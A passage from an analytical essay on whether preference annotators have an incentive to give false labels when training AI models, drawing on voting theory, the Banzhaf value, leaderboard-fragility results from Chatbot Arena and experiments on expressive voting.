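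Retraining would not easily reveal the effect of one label either, because training is partly random. Two runs on identical data produce different networks if, say, the examples arrive in a different order. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, measured this effect in a network that classifies small photographs. They estimated how leaving out each of 20 images, five of them mislabelled, changed the network's accuracy, and repeated this five times with different random seeds. The rankings of the 20 images in different runs had an average correlation of about 0.001, so an image that seemed valuable in one run was no more likely than any other to seem valuable in the next. The estimates for mislabelled images overlapped heavily with those for correctly labelled ones.

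In a network of this kind, one example has a predictable effect only on the average over many possible training runs, but that effect need not be zero. Suppose changing only the random seed typically moves the probability of the beef recipe by a percentage point in either direction, and a false label lowers the average by 0.00007. Nobody could detect that shift without tens of thousands of training runs, yet it is worth the same 70 cents to an annotator who cares about expected results. Unlike a voter, who can at least read whether the election was close, she will never find out what her label did.

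### Two votes that changed a leaderboard

Removing a few preference labels can sometimes change which model comes first on a leaderboard. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would do this. In an archived batch of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two (0.003%) was enough. On MT-bench, where expert annotators compared answers to 80 carefully designed questions, it took 92 of 3,355 (2.7%).

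Huang and colleagues used influence functions to estimate how much each vote affected the gap between two models. They then removed the votes with the largest effects and refitted the scores to confirm that the ranking changed. Testing every possible set of votes would take too long, since there are about 1.65 billion pairs alone. However, the search can miss a smaller set that would also change the ranking, because some votes have a large effect only when removed together.

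Both of the Chatbot Arena votes were on programming prompts, and in both, one of the two leading models (versions of GPT-4) lost to a much weaker opponent. Removing these two votes moved the runner-up into first place. Removing such upsets changes the scores most because a vote's pull on them depends on how unexpected it was. If the scores give a model a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls on them with a strength of 0.95 and a win with a strength of 0.05.

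Unlike removing a vote, reversing one gives the same total push whether the honest vote was an upset or a routine result, as with a flip in DPO. The two voters therefore had no special power to manipulate the ranking. Anyone shown the runner-up against the same opponents could have pushed its score about as far with a false vote.

A dataset's size is a poor guide to how easily its top rank changes. Chatbot Arena had 17 times as many votes as MT-bench, but its leader was far easier to displace. Huang and colleagues found similar fragility in basketball, where removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. The gap between first and second place matters most. When Huang and colleagues removed every Chatbot Arena comparison that involved the runner-up, it took 38 votes to change the leader. When they removed the models in second to fifth place, it took 63, still only about 0.1% of the votes.

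The platform also publishes ranks that allow for uncertainty, by placing one model below another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap. With these ranks, removing 29 votes changed the set of models in first place.

Removing two votes can change which model leads a ranking while barely changing the scores. Two models with almost equal scores each have about an even chance of beating the other, whichever is ahead. A reward model uses the scores rather than the ranking. If two answers have almost equal rewards and β isn't tiny, the trained policy keeps the odds between them close to their starting odds, and reversing their order makes hardly any difference. The order matters much more when β is close to zero, because the policy then gives nearly all the probability to the answer with the higher score.

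The leaderboard also condenses all its votes into one score for each model, and readers look mainly at the top few places. A policy assigns probabilities to a vast number of answers across many prompts, and it has no single first place. The Chatbot Arena result therefore can't be used to estimate δ. It does apply to an annotator who cares about the ranking itself, or who expects a company to use the ranking to choose its next model.

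### Influence before and after the fact

Huang and colleagues knew all 57,477 votes when they searched for the decisive ones. A voter doesn't know the other votes when she chooses, so her expected influence is smaller.

If a candidate wins an election by 5,001 votes to 5,000, each of the 5,001 winning voters can truthfully say that the result would have been different without her. But voting wasn't worth the full value of victory to each of them, because before the election each had only a chance of casting the deciding vote. That chance is about 0.8% if everyone else is equally likely to vote either way. A voter could learn that her vote was pivotal only after the count, so she couldn't have acted on that information when she voted.

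Removing one comparison from Chatbot Arena swapped the models in tenth and eleventh place on its leaderboard, and another single comparison separated twentieth from twenty-first. Finding such pivotal votes somewhere is unsurprising with so many ranks and closely matched models, and it gives a particular visitor little reason to believe that her vote will be one of them.

Huang and colleagues ran a second experiment, closer to the voter's position, in which they removed votes at random 100 times for each dataset. Removing 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, changed the top-ranked model in 23 trials, and removing 0.1%, about 57, changed it in 3. The contest was already almost tied, and removing two well-chosen votes was enough to change the leader. In the other eight datasets, including both sports, removing a random 1% never changed the leader.

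Random removal still understates what a determined voter could do, because she can choose which way her vote pushes. She may also know which contests are close, since a public leaderboard shows the current scores. If she sees that two models are almost level, she has a much better chance of changing their order than someone voting blindly, though the next few votes can reverse the change. An annotator for an ordinary training dataset usually has no running count. She sees only her own comparisons, and the developer fits the model after she has finished.

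The expected value of δ, given what she knows at the time, is therefore the right measure for her decision. When β is moderate, her label moves the policy about equally far in most plausible cases, so she needs to know little about the other annotators. When β is tiny or the outcome is a rank, nearly all of the expected value comes from rare near-ties, so her estimate depends on how likely she thinks near-ties are.

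### What the Banzhaf index averages over

The Banzhaf index, which dates from the 1960s, gives political scientists a measure of a voter's power that doesn't depend on the result of any one election. It counts how often the voter would be pivotal if everyone else voted by tossing a fair coin. Wang and Jia apply the index to data valuation, which gives each training example a number for its contribution to a model.

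Data valuation methods start from the marginal contribution of an example, which is how much better a model performs when it trains on some subset of the data plus that example than on the subset alone. The methods differ in which subsets they use and how they weight them. The leave-one-out method uses only the full dataset without the example, so it measures the example's influence once the other data are known. The Banzhaf value averages the marginal contribution over all subsets of the other examples, with equal weight on each subset. The Shapley value, which is better known, averages within each subset size and then gives every size equal weight.

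In a majority vote among 10,000 people, each voter has a Banzhaf index of about 0.008 and a Shapley value of 0.0001. The Shapley value is 1/10,000 because, by definition, identical voters must receive equal values and all the values must add up to one. It also matches the average height of the steps in the recipe example, because both treat every level of support as equally likely. The Banzhaf index treats votes as coin tosses, which almost always split close to 50–50, so it makes near-ties common and gives each voter about 80 times as much power. Neither figure is right for a voter who knows that 60% of the others favour one side.

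With training data, the Banzhaf value averages a label's effect over different subsets of the other labels, whose content stays fixed. Nearly all subsets of a 10,000-label dataset contain between 4,800 and 5,200 labels, so the value roughly measures what a label adds to a random half of the dataset. If the whole dataset favours the beef recipe by 60% to 40%, practically every random half does too, so a label is almost never pivotal. If the whole dataset is evenly split, a random half ties about 0.8% of the time, as often as voters who toss coins. The value therefore depends on the general leaning of the labels people actually gave, rather than on whether the final count happens to be an exact tie.

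Wang and Jia chose the Banzhaf value because training is random, which makes performance scores noisy. They prove that, among methods that average marginal contributions in this way, it tolerates the largest errors in those scores before the order of two clearly different examples can reverse. This makes it useful to a developer who has already collected the labels and wants to find the bad ones. An annotator deciding how to label needs to average instead over the labels other people might still give, weighted by how likely she thinks those labels are.

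## How large the annotator's stake can be

An annotator whose label moves a policy one millionth of the way can still gain from lying if she cares enough about where the policy ends up. Suppose a false label costs her three cents in lost pay and effort. If δ is one in a million and she gets no expressive benefit, she gains from lying once her stake B exceeds $30,000.

Most people's selfish stake in a chatbot is far below that. A user who prefers shorter answers might pay $300 to get them for as long as she uses the model, which makes one label worth 0.03 cents to her. The exceptions are mostly commercial. If an annotator owns a cookware company and expects $5 million in extra profit if the model starts recommending its pans, the same label is worth $5.

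An annotator's selfish stake stays the same as the developer collects more labels, but δ shrinks. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007) make the same point about elections in *Voting as a Rational Choice*. In their example, a million people vote and each of two candidates can expect between 47% and 53% of the vote. A voter who values victory at $10,000 then gains less than ten cents in expectation by voting, and would gain less than one cent if ten million people voted. Their answer to the paradox of voting is that many voters also care about other people, whose combined stake grows with the population. Whether this is enough to make voting worthwhile depends on how fast the chance of deciding the election falls as the population grows.

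### The chance of deciding an election

Owen and Grofman multiplied the chance of a tie in California by the chance that California decided the presidency. Gelman, Silver and Edlin did the same for each state in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (2009), using forecasts from a week before the 2008 election. The average voter had a one in 60 million chance of deciding the election, but the chance was about one in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado. 80,000 Hours' *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?* gives a range from one in 10 million to one in a million for competitive districts in competitive national elections.

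The philosopher Jason Brennan reached a very different result in his 2011 book *The Ethics of Voting*. He supposed that one candidate's victory is worth $33 billion to the public, that 122,293,322 people vote, as in the 2004 presidential election, and that each of them has a 50.5% chance of supporting her. On these assumptions, a vote for her is worth $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰, which is effectively zero.

Like Owen and Grofman, Brennan used the binomial model, which treats voters as independent tosses of a coin with a known bias. Over 122 million tosses, even a bias of 50.5% makes a tie practically impossible. If the bias is exactly 50%, the same vote is worth more than $1 million. In *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, Zach Barnett (2020) points out that, under this model, a candidate trailing by only one percentage point is about as likely to win or tie as a one-in-a-million event is to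 happen 442 times in a row. Upsets in close elections are much more common than that.

The binomial model leaves out uncertainty about the bias of the coin. A candidate who polls at 50.5% may really have the support of 49% or 52%. Edlin and colleagues therefore start from the uncertainty of the forecast. If the lead could fall anywhere within ten percentage points either way, the chance that one vote decides the election is about 1/(0.2n), or 5/n, where n is the number of voters. If the forecast is accurate to within two points and centred on a tie, the chance is 25/n. They consider 10/n reasonable for a close election. Brennan himself describes both approaches in *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* (2016, revised 2025), his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He writes that voting to change the result is almost never rational on the binomial model, but can be rational on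 statistical estimates in swing states and very close elections.

The philosopher Toby Ord found a lower bound on the chance of a decisive vote that needs no polling data. Andrew Gelman presented it in a blog post, *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*. Ord assumes only that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak. If u is the underdog's chance of winning, the chance of a decisive vote in a simple majority election is at least 2u/n.

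The peak lies on one side of the 50–50 point, or exactly on it, so on the other side the probabilities only rise towards the centre. That side contains all the results in which one candidate wins, so its total probability is at least u. It consists of about n/2 possible results, so their average probability is at least 2u/n. An exact tie is at least as likely as any of them, so its probability is also at least 2u/n. With a million voters, this bound is one in a million if the candidates are evenly matched, one in 5 million if the underdog has a 10% chance, and one in 50 million if the underdog has a 1% chance.

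The bound is therefore close to 1/n only in a competitive race. In the discussion under his post, Gelman cites California, where 15 to 20 million people vote for president. The chance of a tie there is far below one in 20 million, because the trailing candidate has almost no chance of winning the state.

Barnett gets a higher floor by also assuming that if the leading candidate fails to win a majority, she has at least an even chance of coming within ten points of her opponent. The leader came that close in 11 of the 12 upsets he found in US Senate races from 2010 to 2018. Suppose a million other people vote and the underdog has a 10% chance of winning. The leader then has at least a 5% chance of finishing between 45% and 50%. That range contains about 50,000 possible results, and a tie is at least as likely as any other result in it, so the probability of a tie is at least 5% divided by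 50,000, or one in a million.

The assumption of a single peak can fail. Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker than It May Seem*, imagine a candidate who is heading for 52%, with 4% of the electorate ready to vote however their guru tells them. If the guru keeps supporting her, she gets about 52%, and if he changes his mind, about 48%. A result near 50% is unlikely either way, so the distribution has two peaks with a valley at the tie. A polling error that pollsters have either corrected completely or missed completely also produces two peaks. One explanation for the surprise of 2016 is that some polls included too few white voters without a college education. Liron and Enoch don't claim to know how often such valleys occur, and they think Barnett is right that others have dismissed voting too hastily.

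This dispute matters for annotators only when the outcome is discrete or β is tiny, because a label's influence depends on a near-tie only in those cases.

### Stakes that grow with the population

Edlin and colleagues write the stake of a voter who cares about others as

B = B_self + α × N × B_soc.

B_self is what victory is worth to her personally, N is the number of people the election affects, and B_soc is the average benefit to each of them, as she sees it. α is the weight she gives to a stranger's dollar compared with her own, from zero if she is purely selfish to one if she is perfectly impartial. Her vote has a K/n chance of being decisive, where n is the number of voters and K is larger in closer races, so the social part of her expected benefit is α × K × B_soc × N/n. If the same share of the population votes in large and small electorates, N/n is constant and the social part doesn't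 depend on the size of the electorate.

Suppose again that each candidate can expect between 47% and 53%, and that a third of the population votes. If the better candidate would benefit each citizen by $10, one vote is worth $10 × 3/0.12 = $250 to the public. Voters with an α of 0.1 would value that at $25, which may well be more than half an hour of their time is worth. In 2008, a difference of $10 to each of about 300 million Americans would have come to $3 billion, so a vote with an estimated one in 60 million chance of deciding the election was worth $50 to the public.

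Barnett argues that voting is worthwhile for someone who weighs everyone's interests equally if two conditions hold. The average benefit per citizen must be more than twice the cost of voting, and the chance of casting the decisive vote must be at least 1/N, where N is the number of citizens. The benefit can be large enough, he notes, because the US government raises about $10,000 a year per citizen in taxes, so a candidate who would spend it 5% more efficiently is worth an extra $500 per citizen. In Brennan's example of a $33 billion candidate, a 1/N chance makes a vote worth about $135 to the public.

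The factor of two arises because a vote that breaks a tie only raises the chance of victory from one half to one. It doesn't apply to an annotator choosing between an honest and a false label, because she has to submit one of them. If the other labels are evenly split and the majority decides, her label determines the whole outcome.

On this account, even a mostly selfish person who votes rationally in a large election should vote for what she thinks is good for the public, because her expected selfish benefit approaches zero as the electorate grows. Surveys fit this fairly well. In the British Election Study of 2001, 66% of respondents called political activity a good way to get benefits for groups that people care about, such as pensioners, while only 25% called it a good way to get benefits for themselves and their families. Edlin and colleagues describe their evidence as suggestive rather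 than a rigorous test.

They also apply the argument to opinion polls, which resemble preference labelling more closely than elections do. When polls were rare, one respondent out of 1,000 had a real chance of moving a published figure from 49% to 50%. Now that there are many polls, each response matters less, and response rates have fallen dramatically. They acknowledge that the decline has other possible causes, including irritation at telemarketers.

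### Users and labels

In an election, the people affected and the people who vote are roughly the same population, so N/n is a small number such as three. The ratio can be far larger for preference labels, because a few thousand annotators can supply the labels for a model that hundreds of millions of people use.

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If a million labels of equal influence determined the behaviour of a model with that many users, each label would have 1,200 users' worth of effect. With a dataset the size of Community Alignment, the figure would be about 5,100. Suppose an annotator believes that her preferred policy would be worth $10 to each user. By her estimate, the whole change would be worth $12 billion to users in total, and one label's share of it, with a million labels, would be worth $12,000.

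The value of one label to the annotator depends on how much she cares about strangers. The table shows this value, excluding her own interests, if the whole change is worth $10 or one cent to each user.

| Weight on a stranger (α) | $10 per user | 1 cent per user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $12 |
| 1/1,000 | $12 | 1.2 cents |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1.2 cents | 0.0012 cents |
| 1/1,000,000,000 | 0.0012 cents | practically 0 |

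An annotator with an α of one in a thousand would give up a dollar only if strangers gained at least $1,000 from it. Even at this low level of generosity, one label is worth $12 to her when each user has $10 at stake, far more than the three cents that lying costs. With the same stakes, lying pays at any α above one in 400,000. If each user has only a cent at stake, the label is worth 1.2 cents to her, and she is better off being honest.

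These figures are illustrative. The million labels are an invented number, and the calculation assumes that the change reaches every weekly user and that the labels alone determine how far the policy moves. Some of these simplifications understate the effect. If only 5,000 of the million labels affect dietary advice, each of those accounts for the dietary advice of 240,000 users on average, although better dietary advice is worth less to each user than a better model overall. The stakes may also extend beyond users. Barnett's later essay, *Utilitarianism and Voting* (2024), observes that a utilitarian voter also counts animals and future generations. An annotator who picks the lentil recipe for the sake of cattle would likewise be counting animals.

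A large α may be rare. Barnett quotes the philosopher Michael Huemer, who thinks that a typical person values her own life at least thousands of times more than a stranger's, and perhaps millions or billions of times more. Huemer concludes that altruism can't make voting rational for any actual human being. At a weight of one in a thousand, the $250 vote is worth 25 cents to the voter, too little to get her to the polls. Barnett answers that people can be altruistic for a while, when they think about politics or enter a polling booth, even if they are selfish for the rest of the day. The ratio of users to labels is also higher than the ratio of citizens to votes, so an annotator can be much more selfish than a voter and still have a significant stake.

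A more serious doubt is that the formula multiplies by N, which implies that an annotator cares a thousand times as much about a benefit to 1.2 billion people as about the same benefit to 1.2 million. Many people's concern probably grows more slowly. For them, the table overstates what a label is worth, and α would have to fall as the number of users rises.

A large social stake gives an annotator a reason to lie only when her view of what is good for people conflicts with the question the developer asked. If she thinks the more helpful answer is also better for users, the stake gives her a reason to label carefully. At $28 an hour, a label worth $12 to her justifies up to 26 minutes of checking, compared with a few seconds for a label worth four cents. When there is a conflict, the $12 would also justify spending that time working out which false label helps.

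Brennan also argues that people could do more good with the time they spend voting. GISME, an institute at Georgetown University, publishes advice to spend election day working and donate the earnings to an effective charity, which it says would do thousands of times more good than voting. This argument has little force against a false label, which takes scarcely more time than an honest one. An annotator can lie and still donate her wages, although an altruist would also have to count any pay she lost by lying as money she could have given away.

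### Dilution and error

Developers usually train a model further after fitting it to preference labels, which may undo part of a label's effect. In the calculation, this multiplies δ by the share of the effect that survives. If only 1% survives, the $12 label is worth 12 cents, which is still more than the three cents a lie costs. The annotator would earn more by being honest only if the share fell below 0.25%.

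Dilution would remove the incentive altogether if the developer corrected the behaviour that the annotator wanted to change. Suppose a company measures how often its model recommends meat and keeps training until the figure reaches a chosen target. A false label that pushed the model towards lentils would then only cause a slightly larger correction and have almost no final effect. This works only for behaviour that the developer measures and has a target for, so an annotator could still affect the model's many unchecked behaviours.

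The annotator may also be wrong about what is good for users. In *It's EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn't EA* (2020), a short post addressed to effective altruists, Brennan argues that most voters should assume they are as likely to do harm as good. He adds that people often make up how much better one candidate is than another, though they would demand careful evidence before giving to a charity. The Stanford entry concludes that a vote with more power to do good also has more power to do harm.

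Doubt about which policy is better for people reduces the value of her label, just as doubt about which false label would help does. If she is 60% sure which policy is better, and the wrong one would do as much harm as the right one would do good, a fifth of the value remains. If she is also only 75% sure that the false label pushes the policy in the direction she wants, half of that fifth remains, and the label's value falls from $12 to $1.20. Only almost complete uncertainty cancels a stake hundreds of times larger than the cost.

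Brennan thinks that for most people it is almost complete. *Political Beliefs, Uncertainty, and the Expected Value of Paralysis* (2020) replies that this claim needs evidence too. Estimating a candidate's value precisely and robustly would take a lot of work, but so would showing that most people have no good reason to think one candidate better than the other. Barnett takes the worry more seriously. He describes an experiment in which most of those who wanted higher taxes on people earning $250,000 or more then proposed a rate below the existing one. He also cites Diana Mutz's finding that the people most active in politics tend to be the worst at explaining the other side's views.

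An annotator has another reason for doubt, because other people's honest labels are evidence about what users want. If she finds that most of the others prefer the beef recipe, she should ask whether she knows something they don't. She may well, since people can prefer a flattering or unhealthy suggestion that does them no good, but she probably doesn't in matters of taste.

An annotator decides whether to give a false label based on what she believes it would achieve, which may differ from what it would actually achieve. Barnett distinguishes what is rational given a voter's actual beliefs from what would be rational given the beliefs she ought to have. A humble annotator may conclude that she should simply answer the question, but a developer also has to account for an overconfident one, who will still calculate that her label is worth $12.

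Brennan also says that supporters of voting ignore how votes cancel one another. If a vote for one party is like donating $5,000 to charity, he asks, isn't a vote for the other like stealing $5,000? Two annotators with opposite convictions can likewise cancel out each other's lies, but this gives neither a reason to stop. If one returns to honest labelling, the other's lie takes effect unopposed, so each lie is still worth δB to the person who tells it.

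### Disregarding tiny effects

Multiplying a tiny number by an enormous one makes many people uneasy. Barnett admits he sometimes feels the same about voting, and that a one in 100 million chance can seem like something that just won't happen. A person might therefore decide to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake.

Barnett replies with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose that nuclear engineers ignored every chance of one in a million or less, and that each component of a reactor had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. With many components in many reactors, these risks would add up to a catastrophe before long. Barnett doesn't regard the example as conclusive, but he thinks it should make people reluctant to give up the standard method.

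Ignoring tiny probabilities also means ignoring large differences between them. The psychologist Paul Meehl held that once the chance of a decisive vote is known to be below one in 10,000, its exact value no longer matters. Gelman disagrees, because one in a million is very different from one in a billion when multiplied by a large stake. With $12 billion at stake, the expected values are $12,000 and $12.

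The rule applies less to labels, because a label's effect need not be a gamble. If a label raises the probability of a lentil recipe by one in a million, and 1.2 billion users each ask for a recipe once, about 1,200 of them will get lentils instead of beef. Each of these people receives an entirely different recipe, so the effect isn't spread too thinly to notice. Although any one user has only a one-in-a-million chance of a different answer, the annotator is almost certain to change about 1,200 answers. Someone who ignored the small chance for each user separately would overlook all of these changes.

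The case is less clear for a large neural network, because the 1,200 is only an average over possible training runs, and in some of them her false label leads to fewer lentil recipes. An annotator who ignores very small changes in the odds can ignore this one without being inconsistent, and she will then label honestly unless she enjoys lying.

The rule is also safer for her than for Parfit's engineers, because no disaster follows if annotators ignore their influence and answer the question. But if a million annotators share her view of what is good for users, and each ignores a millionth of the change, together they give up all of it, which is a loss by her own standards.

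## Labelling to express a view rather than to change the policy

An annotator who ignores her influence on the policy may still lie because she enjoys it. Choosing a lentil recipe over a better-written beef recipe can feel like standing up for animals, even if the label changes nothing. This satisfaction is the expressive benefit e in the condition for misreporting,

δB + e > g + c.

Adding labels to a dataset makes δ smaller but leaves e unchanged. Suppose that the whole change in policy is worth $10,000 to her, that all labels have equal influence, and that choosing the lentils gives her satisfaction worth one cent. With 10,000 labels, δB is $1, and the satisfaction hardly matters. With a million, δB equals the satisfaction, at one cent. With 100 million, δB is only a hundredth of a cent. If lying costs her half a cent, her influence is then too small a reason to lie, but she still lies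 because of the satisfaction.

Her other costs, c, are also likely to be lower than those of someone who wants to steer the model. She only needs to know which answer she wants to side with, and doesn't have to work out how the developer will use the label or whether it will also reward short answers.

However, the satisfaction may wear off. An annotator can enjoy making a point once, but she probably won't enjoy making it 67 times in a row, and most pairs of answers give her no chance to make it.

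### Voting as cheap expression

In 1984 the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan compared voters to the crowd at a match. Spectators cheer to show loyalty rather than to make the home team win, and voters may want to show their patriotism or their concern for the environment. *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting* (Tyran and Wagner, 2016) traces the idea back to the 1950s and calls *Democracy and Decision* (1993), by Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky, a landmark.

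Brennan and Lomasky's argument depends on a difference between voting and shopping. A shopper who picks one of two coats gets that coat, whereas a voter's choice almost never decides what she gets. Suppose a tax for a good cause would cost her $1,000, but voting for it gives her ten cents' worth of pride. If the decision were hers alone, she would reject the tax. If she had a one in 10,000 chance of deciding, voting for it would cost her ten cents on average, which is exactly what the pride is worth. With any smaller chance, she would vote for it. At one in 60 million, the average for American voters in 2008, the expected cost is less than two thousandths of a cent. Self-interest should therefore play a smaller part in people's votes than in their purchases, which *Voting and Causal Responsibility* (2014) calls the central upshot of the expressive account.

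The philosopher Hartmut Kliemt called this a veil of insignificance. The phrase echoes John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose fair rules because they don't know what their position in society will be. Kliemt's voters know their position, but each vote matters so little that following their conscience is unlikely to hurt their own interests.

Brennan and Lomasky expected people to go to "extremes of expression, both altruistic and malicious" when expressing a view has little consequence for them, and thought that secrecy might favour the malicious kind. DBx (2019), who reproduces the passage in the blog post *Quotation of the Day…*, explains that voting for one option doesn't stop the voter from enjoying the other. The same is true of annotators, who also usually work unobserved.

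People who vote this way can end up with a result they didn't want. Tyran and Wagner give the example of Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Some people who voted to leave out of patriotism or in protest said afterwards they would have voted to remain if they had thought leaving was a real possibility.

An annotator could make the same mistake. Suppose one answer mocks a politician she dislikes and the other is civil and, in her view, more helpful. She would pay $10,000 for models that never mock politicians, but her label has an influence of only one in a million on the policy, so choosing the mocking answer costs her one cent by her own standards. If the amusement of choosing it is worth five cents to her, she chooses it, even though she would choose the civil answer if her label alone determined the policy.

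The vegetarian annotator faces no such conflict, because giving the lentil label both moves the policy toward what she wants and feels good. When δ shrinks, she loses the first reason for lying but keeps the second.

Some people vote even when they have no hope of affecting the result. In French presidential elections, voters in some overseas territories have voted after exit polls from mainland France were public. Tyran and Wagner cite an estimate that this news cut turnout there by about 11%, so most of the people who would have voted without it still did. They may have voted out of duty or habit rather than to express support for a candidate.

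Expression can't be the only motive, though. Dowding points out that voters get upset when they learn that someone tampered with the ballot box and their votes didn't count, which shouldn't bother a person who only wanted to express herself. An annotator can similarly ask herself whether she would give the same false label if she knew that the developer would delete it.

Her answer may still leave her motive unclear. Dowding discusses voters who want to have a "useful effect", such as adding one more vote to a majority of 30,012, and suspects that this is "an expressive value masquerading as an instrumental one". An annotator who wants to have done something for animals is like these voters. She would mind if the developer deleted her label, but her satisfaction wouldn't fall to a hundredth if the dataset grew from a million labels to 100 million. Her satisfaction therefore belongs in e,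 even though it depends on her label being used.

### Honest, expressive and instrumental labels

Three vegetarian annotators, Anna, Beth and Clara, may all choose the lentil recipe for different reasons.

Anna's task is to choose the recipe she would rather receive. She would rather receive one she can eat, so her label is honest. It reflects her values because she was asked about them.

Beth has to pick the recipe with the clearer instructions. She finds the beef recipe clearer, but chooses the lentil one because she doesn't want to endorse meat. She would make the same choice even if she knew nobody would use the label.

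Clara has the same task as Beth and gives the same false label, but she does it to make future models recommend less meat. If she learned that the developer would delete the label, she would have no reason to lie.

Only Clara engages in instrumental manipulation. But she and Beth give the same label, so their labels have the same effect on the policy in training. The formula Yang and colleagues derived for a flipped label depends on β and the features of the two answers, not on the annotator's motive.

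Expressive labels also do not necessarily cancel out the way random mistakes tend to. Suppose that 6,000 of 10,000 annotators find the beef recipe clearer, but 200 of those 6,000 choose the lentils on principle. The split changes from 60–40 to 58–42. With β = 1 and even starting odds, the trained policy then recommends beef 58% of the time instead of 60%, even if none of the 200 care what it recommends.

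A developer could try to prevent false labels with a strategyproof training rule. This would remove Clara's reason to lie but not Beth's, because Beth isn't trying to get a better policy. A pay gap larger than e could deter both.

### Experiments on votes that rarely decide

Laboratory tests of Brennan and Lomasky's theory usually start from a thought experiment that the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1971. A person who wouldn't give $100 to a charity might still vote for a $100 tax on everyone to fund it, because her vote is unlikely to determine whether she pays. If this is right, people should vote more generously as their chance of deciding the outcome falls.

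*Voting when Money and Morals Conflict* (Tyran, 2002; final version 2004) tested the prediction in classrooms with 220 participants. Each participant had about $10 and voted on whether everyone would donate the money to a charity. According to *Social information and bandwagon behaviour in voting* (Bischoff and Egbert, 2010), participants made the decision five times, each time with a different approval threshold, and first stated how many of the others they expected to approve. The experimenter then carried out one of the five decisions, chosen at random.

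A participant who expects 90% approval when the threshold is 50% can approve without much risk that her vote will cost her money. The same holds if she expects 10%. Her vote is most likely to decide the outcome when she expects a result near the threshold, so the theory predicts that approval will be lowest there. Tyran found instead that participants tended to approve more often the more approval they expected, across the whole range. Of the participants, 56.4% voted the same way at all five thresholds, and only a small fraction of the others switched as the theory predicts. Tyran concluded that expressive voting was common but that its low cost didn't explain it.

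One possible explanation is that people like to vote with the majority. Another, which Bischoff and Egbert note, is that people overestimate how many others share their views. A participant's decision to donate would then lead her to expect high approval, not the other way round.

To separate the two, Bischoff and Egbert ran votes on eight charitable causes with 418 students, who each stood to keep or donate €10. They told some groups how economics students had voted in earlier sessions and other groups how management students had voted. Both sets of figures were real, and they differed considerably for five of the causes. In all five, the groups that saw the higher figure expected more approval and voted for the donation more often. People's expectations of others therefore influence their votes. According to Tyran and Wagner, the version published in 2013 also found that students voted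 for donating more often when they thought they were less likely to be decisive. An annotator rarely sees how others have labelled a pair, so she has less opportunity to follow a majority.

Timothy Feddersen, Sean Gailmard and Alvaro Sandroni had more direct control over each voter's chance of deciding the outcome in an experiment with 104 participants, published in 2009. The active voters could choose an option that paid them more or an option that was fairer and gave the group a larger total. They could also abstain, which saved them a small fee. The researchers picked one active voter at random and carried out her choice instead of counting votes. With ten active voters, each knew she had a 10% chance of deciding for everyone. In groups of four to 24 people, this chance ranged from 9% to 100%. The fair option got a larger share of the votes cast when the chance was smaller, as the theory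 predicts, although it got less than half of the votes overall.

Emir Kamenica and Louisa Egan Brad found no such effect in a larger study, published in 2014. They divided 459 participants into groups of nine, gave them $5, $10 or $15 each, and asked whether the group should share the money equally. Some groups decided by majority vote. In others, one randomly chosen member decided alone, while the other eight said what they would have chosen, knowing that their answers wouldn't count. Overall, 49% of choices favoured sharing. People were no more willing to choose against their own financial interest when their choice was less likely to count, or couldn't count at all. This conclusion held even without the eight bystanders, who may have imagined themselves in the decider's place.

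The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. Feddersen and colleagues changed the chance that one vote would decide the outcome by changing the number of active voters, which may affect how people think about fairness. Their fair option also increased the group's total payoff, whereas sharing in the other study only moved money from richer members to poorer ones. Tyran and Wagner add that picking one voter at random makes the chance of deciding unusually obvious. It also puts the whole responsibility on one person, unlike an ordinary vote.

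A third study tested much smaller chances of casting the deciding vote. Moses Shayo and Alon Harel (2012) divided 360 participants into groups of six that had to distribute $50. Among members who had money at stake, 29% voted for an equal split when the chance was 24%, and 40% did so when it was 0.01%. The difference fits the theory but is only weakly significant. At the 0.01% chance, a selfish vote is worth at most half a cent, yet around 60% of these members still didn't vote for an equal split. Either voting for one gave them almost no expressive benefit, or they didn't weigh that benefit against such a small expected loss.

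When a choice hardly matters, people may choose carelessly, and a careless vote for the fair option looks like an expressive one. It would be easy to misread annotators' labels in the same way. Shayo and Harel also included a third option, which paid the voter as much as the selfish one but left the others worse off. Neither a selfish nor a fair-minded voter has a reason to choose it, so votes for it indicate how common errors are.

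Tyran and Wagner count two studies that clearly support the theory, three that support it weakly and four that don't. In a later experiment that supports the theory, Ginzburg and Lekfuangfu (2022) found that larger committees and stricter voting rules raised the share of votes for a charitable proposal. Outside the laboratory, Meya, Poutvaara and Schwager (2020) studied referenda in which university students voted on whether to buy heavily discounted transport and culture tickets for everyone. They found that students' votes depended strongly on how much they stood to save. They rule out purely expressive voting, though social or expressive motives were decisive for a significant minority.

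The experiments tested whether expression becomes more common as the chance of deciding the outcome falls, so their mixed results don't show that expressive labels are rare. Beth can lie without any such increase, because she does so whenever her satisfaction exceeds g + c, which can be close to zero at flat pay.

The negative results are a bigger problem for the argument that annotators have no reason to manipulate. That argument depends on people caring less about the effect of a choice as the effect becomes less likely or smaller. Kamenica and Egan Brad's participants behaved much the same whether their choice was certain to count or certain not to. If annotators are like them, an annotator who would lie if her label determined the whole policy may also lie when it is one among a million.

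### Paying people to give accurate answers

Survey answers usually don't decide anything, so they are a good place to look for people answering to express a view. American surveys often find that supporters of the two main parties disagree about plain facts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Political Ignorance and Partisan Bias Go Down When Survey Respondents Are Rewarded* says that Republicans overestimate unemployment and inflation when a Democrat is president, and that Democrats have the opposite bias. Respondents may believe their answers, or they may be showing support for their party.

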